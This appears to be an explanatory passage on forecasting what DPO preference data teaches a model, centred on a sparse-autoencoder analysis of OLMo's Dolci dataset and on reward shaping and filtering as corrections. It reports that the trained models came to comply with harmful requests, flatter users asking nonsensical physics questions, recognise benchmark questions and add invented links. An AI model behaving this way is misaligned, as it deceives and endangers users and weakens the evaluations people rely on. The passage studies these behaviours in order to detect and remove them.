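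The ranking doesn't explain why the harmful pairs prevailed. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite pattern, with a chosen answer that refused and a rejected one that complied. When the researchers grouped pairs by their similarity to test prompts, they found clusters of both kinds, so the dataset favoured compliance in some pairs and refusal in others. A list of the most influential pairs doesn't show the net effect of all the pairs, which depends on how many favour each behaviour, how strongly each one affects the query and how quickly its weight shrinks during training.

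### Inspecting preference data before training

Adding up what the examples in a dataset teach could reveal a problem before any model is trained on them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* on Dolci, the OLMo 3 preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept, such as a refusal or a table.

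They first grouped together features that tend to be active at the same time. They also grouped the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was chosen. For pair i and feature group m, u is the share of the group's features that are active only in the chosen answer minus the share active only in the rejected one. The prediction for a group of pairs B is:

$$\Delta_{B,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i\in B}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i\notin B}[u_{i,m}]$$

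Suppose the average of u for refusal features is −0.30 among pairs about crime fiction and +0.05 among other pairs. Then Δ is −0.35, so the labels on crime fiction favour compliance much more than the other labels do. Subtracting the average for other pairs removes differences between chosen and rejected answers that occur throughout the data, such as chosen answers activating more features because they are longer.

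This version looks for concepts that the labels favour or penalise across the dataset. A second version starts from a type of prompt and looks for differences between the chosen and rejected answers to it. It can find narrower lessons, in groups that are often only about 0.1% of the pairs.

To check both versions, Bhalla and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B after SFT, sampled answers before and after DPO, and measured how much each group of features had changed. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes for the first version (R² = 0.9) and 58% for the second. The prompts came from Dolci, so the test doesn't show how well the predictions hold for unfamiliar prompts. It also uses the same features to make the predictions and to measure the outcome, and users might not notice a change in those features.

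Separate tests of behaviour partly fill this gap. The analysis found many pairs whose labels favoured compliance with harmful requests, and DPO did make the model comply more often than it had after SFT. The same happened with two OLMo models and with Llama-3.1-70B. Ai2 (2026), the institute that made OLMo and Dolci, describes how the researchers traced part of this change to individual pairs. They could do this because Ai2 publishes the chosen and rejected answers along with the models from each stage of training.

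The second version also predicted four narrower changes, and all four appeared after DPO. The model flattered users who asked nonsensical physics questions, wrote fan fiction about characters passing gas in a pond and killing the fish, recognised which benchmark a question came from, and added more links to answers on sensitive subjects. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary by the same researchers, the links were almost always invented. Developers would be unlikely to think of testing for the fan fiction, and the flattery was confined to such a narrow subject that general tests of sycophancy showed almost no change.

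Goodfire argues that this method has an advantage over having a language model read the dataset, because the language model would have to predict what the trained model will learn. The summary gives no results for that alternative, and the comparison is important because language model judges have done well in other tests. Goodfire is also building the method into a product it sells.

The method can also miss changes that come from the way DPO works. It assumes that a concept will become more common in the model's answers if it is more common in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones. If both answers in a pair are refusals, their refusal features hardly differ, so the method predicts no change. But in Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on such pairs made models refuse less. The comparison also leaves out the model's usual answer, which may be safer than even the chosen one.

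Once they had found an unwanted concept, Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the model from learning it. Their most reliable method for restoring refusals, reward shaping, subtracts a measure of the concept from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here, s measures how strongly the answer shows the concept, and λ sets the strength of the correction. To encourage a concept such as refusing harmful requests, the developer reverses the sign. This made the models refuse more harmful requests and preserved much of DPO's improvement on other tasks. Reward shaping can therefore teach more of a behaviour than the data does, whereas filtering can only remove some of what the data teaches.

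To create a test with a known cause, the researchers rewrote 5% of the SFT answers to mention goblins and, for 5% of the DPO prompts, added new pairs whose chosen answers mentioned them. The model then brought up goblins in about half of its answers on general tests. Filtering, reward shaping and two other methods all reduced this substantially. The researchers knew which trait they had planted and made separate examples to measure it, so the test provides better evidence about removing a trait than about discovering one.

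Concepts that occur together were harder to separate. When the researchers targeted one kind of formatting, such as bold text, other kinds usually became less common too. Of the four narrower behaviours, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount, even with the best correction. Removing the fan fiction pairs from Dolci did not fully prevent DPO from increasing that behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues then found a much larger group of similar stories in OLMo's SFT data, and suggest that other pairs in Dolci strengthened a tendency the model already had.
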